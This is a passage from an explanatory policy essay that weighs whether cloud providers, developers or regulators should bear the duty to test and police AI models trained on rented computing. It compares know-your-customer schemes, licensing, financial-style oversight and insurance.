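The November export rule deals with this more effectively by making companies ask about customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), chip suppliers must find out whether a foreign data centre's customers include restricted companies, and BIS expects the data centres to check their customers too. The law firms differ in how they describe what happens if a data centre won't provide information about its customers. Katten says the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, while Jones Day calls the refusal a warning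 sign. The difference could matter in court because a presumption of knowledge counts against the supplier from the start, whereas the supplier can investigate and explain a warning sign.

On either reading, a foreign data centre that refuses to find out who its customers are may have trouble buying more chips. This method works because a customer can state where it is headquartered and a supplier can check. If providers had a similar duty to ask whether a model is dangerous, a developer that had never tested its model would often honestly answer no.

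## Should cloud providers carry more of the duty?

A duty to ask about danger achieves little unless someone also has a duty to look for it. Lawmakers could assign the duty to look for danger to the developer, the provider or a public body. The choice depends largely on which of them can prevent harm at a reasonable cost, and on what happens if that party fails.

### The case for leaving the duty with the developer

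The developer chooses the training data and knows what it wants the model to do. It can test the model during the run, change its plans if a dangerous ability appears, and decide whether to publish the weights. AWS sees billing records, some power readings and perhaps a sentence about the project's purpose. If AWS had a duty to prevent dangerous models, it would have to rely on what the developer said or open files it has promised not to access.

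A clear division of duties also makes them harder to evade. If two companies share one duty, each can blame the other, as Capital One and Amazon did in Quebec. ShanShan Pa, writing for ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, recommends dividing duties for AI as the cloud does, because this reduces ambiguity and lets each organisation focus its resources on its own part. She compares the maker of an AI model to a car manufacturer, the platform that offers it to a dealership, and the user to a driver. By that comparison, a developer that trains a model from scratch is the manufacturer, and AWS is more like the factory's landlord, which few people would expect to test the cars for safety.

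It is also hard to say where a wider duty would stop. The small developer could not have trained its model without electricity, funding and Nvidia's chips. If supplying a necessary input were enough to create a duty, the suppliers of all three would have one.

Cloud providers, however, have more precise control than the other suppliers, even though they know less than the developer. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) observes that a seller cannot take chips back or control their use after export, whereas a cloud provider can limit or cut off a customer's computing at any time. An electricity company can cut off a building, but it cannot easily single out one customer's training run inside it.

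### The case for moving some of it

When AWS and the developer agree on a price, neither has to consider the hospital's losses. Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction an externality. AWS's indemnity does not remove this externality, because it only shifts losses between AWS and the developer.

The usual remedy is to make the developer pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm. This works poorly if the developer has little money, which the economist Steven Shavell called the "judgment proof problem" in a 1986 article. Suppose the model, if untested, has a 1% chance of leading to an attack that costs the hospital $50 million. The developer has $1 million, and good testing by outside specialists costs $300,000.

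Expected loss to the hospital: 1% × $50 million = $500,000

Expected payment by the developer: 1% × $1 million = $10,000

If testing prevented four out of five attacks, it would save the hospital $400,000 on average, more than the test costs. But it would save the developer only $8,000, so a developer that cared only about money would skip the test, even if it knew a court would hold it liable.

Another reason to involve the provider is that it can act before a model's weights are released. AWS can switch off the machines during a training run. Regulators could also act then, but only if they knew about the run, and the provider is one of the few parties that could tell them. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them, though a court can still award damages after an attack.

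These arguments justify giving someone other than the developer a reason to prevent harm, but they do not show that it should be AWS in every case. Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect if insurers charged much higher premiums for untested models. Insurers would have the same difficulty setting a price as under the no-fault insurance in Singapore's framework.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

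The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a way to approach such questions in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should reduce the total cost of accidents and their prevention by looking for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. In 1972, he and Jon Hirschoff put the test slightly differently, looking for the party best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it and to act on the result.

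Their version matters here because a party may have a cheap way to prevent harm without knowing when to use it. AWS can stop a training run almost for free, but it usually cannot tell which run to stop. The answer therefore changes from one task to the next:

| Task | Who can probably do it most cheaply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the training data | Developer | It selects the data and knows why |
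| Test for dangerous abilities | Developer with its own experts; otherwise a laboratory that tests many models | Building the tests is expensive, but reusing them is cheaper |
| Verify the customer's identity | Provider | It already signs the contract and takes payment |
| Protect the weights from theft | Each party on its own layer | Neither can secure the whole system |
| Stop a run after a credible warning | Provider, if the developer will not | It controls the machines |
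| Decide whether to publish | Developer | It can keep the weights private at little direct cost |

Testing is the hardest of these duties. Specialists have to write the tests, and in fields such as biology they may need secure facilities. If a laboratory spread those costs over many models, it might test the small developer's model for $60,000 instead of $300,000. A large provider could run such a laboratory, but so could a government or an independent company.

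The law could encourage testing without making AWS do it. Suppose AWS had to pay any damages that the developer could not. In the example, AWS would face an expected loss of 1% of $49 million, or $490,000, and testing would reduce this by $392,000. AWS would then have a reason to require a $60,000 test in its contract, or to pay for one. It could choose the cheapest competent tester and would not need to read the training data itself.

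A duty to act on warnings is easier to defend. The day-12 warning gives AWS a specific lead, which it can follow up with the developer. AWS would need staff to read such warnings and would have to suspend a run in serious cases, but it would not have to watch every customer. Some reports would be false, perhaps sent by a developer's rivals, so AWS should have to investigate before it stops work for long.

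Calabresi also distinguished between preventing accidents and spreading their costs. The developer may be best placed to avoid publishing a dangerous model and still be the worst party to pay for the attack. A law could leave the decision to publish with the developer and either require it to buy insurance or make a richer company pay what the developer cannot.

### Shared fate and secure defaults

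Google Cloud presents shared fate as an answer to the weaknesses of the shared-responsibility model. It gives customers recommended designs and ready-made code with secure settings switched on, and it updates and tests many of these itself. In ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility*, Nick Godfrey of Google Cloud says providers using early versions of the shared-responsibility model gave customers documents about good practice but largely left them to defend their systems alone. He wants security-critical features to be on by default.

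Shared fate also includes help with insurance. Google worked with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz on its Risk Protection Program, which measures how well a customer has secured its cloud systems. The customer can send the results to the insurers and ask for a quote. The insurers provide the cover, so Google does not pay part of the customer's losses under the program.

All of this concerns the customer's own security. It would help the small developer protect its weights, but it would not protect the hospital if the developer published them. Google could extend shared fate by offering tests for dangerous abilities and helping developers insure against harm to outsiders. The measures Google Cloud currently lists include neither.

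Secure by design is a broader policy with a similar aim. In 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies urged software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security rather than leave customers to fix unsafe products. In 2024, AWS, Google and Microsoft signed CISA's voluntary pledge, which set goals such as increasing the use of multi-factor authentication. The policy moves work to the maker because one engineer who changes a default can keep thousands of customers from making the same mistake. This reasoning is close to Calabresi's, and it fits the metadata service in the Capital One case and the missing multi-factor authentication in the Snowflake case.

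A safe default has less effect on a customer who wants the unsafe result. Ryan Kalember of the security company Proofpoint told ITPro that his company would not overhaul customers' settings without consulting them, though it had considered making some risky settings very hard to choose. Amazon already does this when customers try to let anyone on the internet read a storage folder.

A provider could apply the same approach to fine-tuning on a managed service. It could test every new model for dangerous abilities unless the customer gave a reason to skip the test, and show the customer the results before anyone used the model. This would help a developer that had never thought about testing, but it would not stop a hostile one. It would also be hard to build into a bare rented machine, where the customer chooses all the software.

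### Two plans for knowing the customer

Know-your-customer schemes require a cloud provider to check its customers as well as its own products. Egan and Heim proposed one for the largest AI training runs, with an initial threshold near the amount of computing used to train models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 20 times the small developer's run.

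A provider would have to identify a customer approaching the threshold, along with its directors, senior managers and ultimate owners, and check the information the customer gave against government registers. The customer would also describe its purpose in general terms. Egan and Heim suggest that the provider track the computing used, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

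The government would write a profile of high-risk customers, and the provider would report any customer that matched it. The profile might include unclear funding, close ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing than the most advanced models normally need. The government could then order the provider to pause or end its service to a customer that had broken the scheme's rules. This would go further than the 2023 US executive order and the rules proposed under it. As Heim and colleagues noted, the order and proposed rules gave officials no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer merely because someone might later misuse the customer's model.

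Egan and Heim took the idea from banking, where its early history is discouraging. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Some customers then began splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, much as a developer might split a training run. Egan and Heim suggest that providers could compare customers through private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

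Under Egan and Heim's scheme, officials would learn who was training a very large model, but the scheme itself would not require a safety test. Egan and Heim expect that governments could later make safe-development practices a condition of access. They acknowledge that some less advanced models, which need little computing power, already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They would rely on other safeguards for those models rather than lower the threshold.

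Microsoft had proposed a stricter plan in May 2023, in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. The developer of a highly capable model would need a licence, for which Microsoft suggested conditions such as advance notice of large training runs, assessments of dangerous abilities, and extensive tests by internal and outside experts before release. The operator of the data centre would need its own licence, with requirements for cybersecurity, physical security and a "safety architecture".

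Microsoft also applied the banking principle in reverse. Developers would have to "know the cloud", meaning that they could deploy powerful models only in licensed data centres. Operators would help the regulator confirm that developers had the right licences, and might report computing use that looked like a large training run. In sensitive cases, operators would also have to know who was using the model.

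This plan requires a test between training and release without asking the cloud provider to judge the model. AWS would check that the developer had a licence and a regulator would decide what the developer had to prove, which is a sensible division of labour. The plan also suits Microsoft, since a large company can meet licensing conditions that a smaller competitor might not. Microsoft said that a licence holder need not be a giant cloud company and that developers could qualify with their own data centres, but few could afford them.

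Like Egan and Heim, Microsoft wanted to cover only a small number of advanced models. It suggested starting with a threshold based on computing power, which it called an imperfect measure, and later replacing it with one based on what a model can do. That change would matter to the hospital, because a capability threshold could cover a dangerous model that cost only $576 to fine-tune. But someone would have to test the model to know whether the threshold applied.

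### Public oversight on the financial model

Financial regulators have instead begun to supervise cloud companies directly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, regulators can designate a technology supplier as critical if many financial firms depend on it. That November, ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list, which had 19 companies. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* names AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them.

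A lead overseer can demand information from a designated company, investigate it and inspect its premises, according to Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight*. Ordinary customers have no such powers and have to rely on auditors' reports.

The United Kingdom has a similar regime for "critical third parties", which applied first to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, from 13 July 2026. The companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). Regulators can make and enforce rules for them. The Treasury added five more companies in November, including Bloomberg and BlackRock, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

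Both regimes protect the financial system from interruptions. The British rules cover only the important services that a company supplies to finance, so they don't cover the small developer's training run. Europe's financial supervisors addressed even their July 2026 statement on the most advanced AI models to banks and other financial firms. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) explains that the statement created no new legal duties for AI suppliers, though they should expect harder questions and stricter contracts from their financial customers.

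Governments could apply the same method to AI development. A regulator with these powers could check how AWS handles warnings, whether it verifies large customers, and whether it can stop a run quickly. It could do this without reading every customer's files. But it would need a new legal mandate and staff who understand AI, which could take years. Parliament passed the law behind the British regime in 2023, the rules took effect in January 2025, and the first designations came 18 months later.

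These proposals would require quite different things:

| Remedy | What the provider would do | Who would have to test the model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Offer secure designs, advice and help with insurance | Nobody |
| Secure by design | Make safe settings the default | Nobody, unless the provider made a test one of the defaults |
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Verify large customers, keep records, report some customers and obey orders to stop | Nobody at first |
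| Microsoft's licensing plan | Obtain a licence, know its customers and help check developers' licences | Developer and outside experts |
| Oversight like that in finance | Answer questions, admit inspectors and report incidents | Nobody, under the present regimes |

### Privacy, and work that moves elsewhere

Customers rent machines partly because providers promise not to look inside. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, that checks on cloud customers conflict with other rules, including privacy rules. Egan and Heim recall Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI over access to a locked phone, and expect a similar reaction from the industry if a scheme seriously weakens customers' privacy.

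How strong the privacy objection is depends on what the provider must do. Egan and Heim's checks use company records and billing data, most of which the provider already has. Requiring a test certificate would reveal the test result but not the training data. *Beyond Training* points out that monitoring how people use a finished model is more intrusive, because the provider has to monitor individual requests. For managed services, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* suggests automated monitoring that keeps and inspects logs only after a highly precise filter has found signs of particular kinds of misuse. Privacy is therefore a strong reason against general monitoring but a fairly weak one against identifying large customers.

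Customers could also avoid the rules by buying their own chips or renting them abroad. Egan and Heim would consider extending their scheme to companies that train models on their own large clusters, though they think this would probably need new legal authority. For foreign data centres, they propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fail to meet them. The United States could also withhold chips from those that refused to cooperate. Its November 2026 export rule already makes foreign data centres check their customers in return for access to chips.

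These replies work better for large runs than for small ones. A developer that needs tens of thousands of chips has few providers to choose from, but one that needs eight chips for a day can rent them from many companies or use a machine that a university already owns. *Beyond Training* cites an argument that highly capable models with public weights make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete. For small jobs, governments would probably achieve more by having the original developer test, before publishing the weights, how easily others could make its model dangerous.

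### Private judges and small customers

If AWS had to pay for criminals' attacks, it might reject both criminals and security researchers whose work looks similar, because rejecting a researcher would lose it only one customer. Banks have reacted similarly to money-laundering rules, closing the accounts of charities and money-transfer businesses that were lawful but expensive to check. A few large cloud companies could end up deciding which AI research the rest of the world is allowed to do.

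Having a public authority make the difficult judgments would help. Under Microsoft's plan, the provider might report a large run for a regulator to investigate, and under Egan and Heim's, the government would write the high-risk profile. A fair scheme would also need to give a suspended developer the reasons, a quick decision and an appeal. These protections would cost money and cause delays, but a developer has no comparable protection today if AWS suspends it under the contract.

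Providers would probably pass much of the cost of the checks on to customers through higher prices. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies in the United States spent $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. They expect their scheme to cost much less because it would affect only the largest providers and a small number of customers.

In the hospital example, a $60,000 test would add less than 3% to the developer's $2.2 million bill. For the customer who fine-tunes a model on eight chips, the same test would cost more than 100 times the $576 rental. Requiring every customer to test would end most such small projects, nearly all of which are harmless. A better rule might cover only customers who plan to publish a model that started from one with known dangerous abilities. Alternatively, governments could pay for the tests. The narrower rule would depend on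 what customers say about their starting models and their plans, although on a managed service the provider can see which model the customer chose.

Egan and Heim also suggest a light identity check for all customers and fuller investigations above their threshold. That would spare small developers most of the cost, but the developer whose model the gang used against the hospital would also avoid the fuller investigation.

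### Providers that compete with their customers

The largest providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are poor candidates for neutral gatekeepers because they both compete with and invest in some of the developers that rent their machines. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Microsoft also built a supercomputer in Iowa for OpenAI, with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips that no other customer could use.

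These interests could distort a provider's judgment in either direction. The provider might delay a rival's training run over a minor doubt, or learn from customer checks when the rival planned to release its next model. It might also overlook a warning about a company in which it held a multibillion-dollar stake, especially if it would also lose rental income by suspending that company. Outsiders would have trouble proving either bias, because a provider can usually give a plausible excuse for suspending a customer or leaving it alone.

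Some of this is manageable. A provider could keep the staff who check customers separate from those who build its own models, and send sensitive information straight to a regulator. Independent testers could use the same method to examine the models of the provider's partners and rivals. A regulator with inspection powers like those of financial supervisors could compare how the provider treated partners and rivals.

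The regulator could also become dependent on the industry. Egan and Heim warn that providers understand the technology better than officials do, and recommend bringing in outside researchers and experienced foreign regulators to reduce the risk of capture. This is a serious weakness in any scheme that large providers help to design, including Microsoft's. But leaving everything to the contract does not remove the conflict of interest, because the contract already lets the provider suspend its rivals.

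### One accountable party or two checks

CoSAI's rule of one accountable party says little about what should happen when that party makes a mistake. Suppose the developer's tests miss 20% of dangerous models, and a second check by someone else misses 30%. If the two checks fail independently, the chance that both miss the same model is:

20% × 30% = 6%

A second check can therefore remove most of the remaining danger even if it is worse than the first. The benefit shrinks if both checks use the same test questions, because they will tend to miss the same things. If AWS only reads the developer's test report, its check may add almost nothing when the test was bad, though it would still catch a developer that had not tested at all.

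The second check may also make the first one worse, because a developer that expects AWS to find any problem may spend less on its own tests. With the figures above, adding AWS's check would leave the public worse off only if the developer's miss rate rose from 20% to more than about 67%.

Financial regulation deals with this by keeping the customer fully responsible while adding duties for its supplier, so a bank cannot excuse its own failure by pointing out that a regulator had inspected AWS. National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026) stresses that British banks must still manage the risks from their cloud companies. In the EU, according to Libnanews' *Banks*, the European Central Bank will tell banks about risks the overseer identifies at a supplier so that the banks can act on them.

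A similar arrangement for AI could satisfy CoSAI's rule if it treated each check as a separate activity. The developer would be responsible for testing its model properly, and the provider for verifying the customer, responding to credible warnings and, where the law required a test, refusing to host or list the model without evidence of one. AWS would not be to blame for accepting a convincing certificate from a developer that had lied about the test. But if the developer sent no certificate and AWS listed the model anyway, both would have failed in their duties, and the hospital could have a claim against each.
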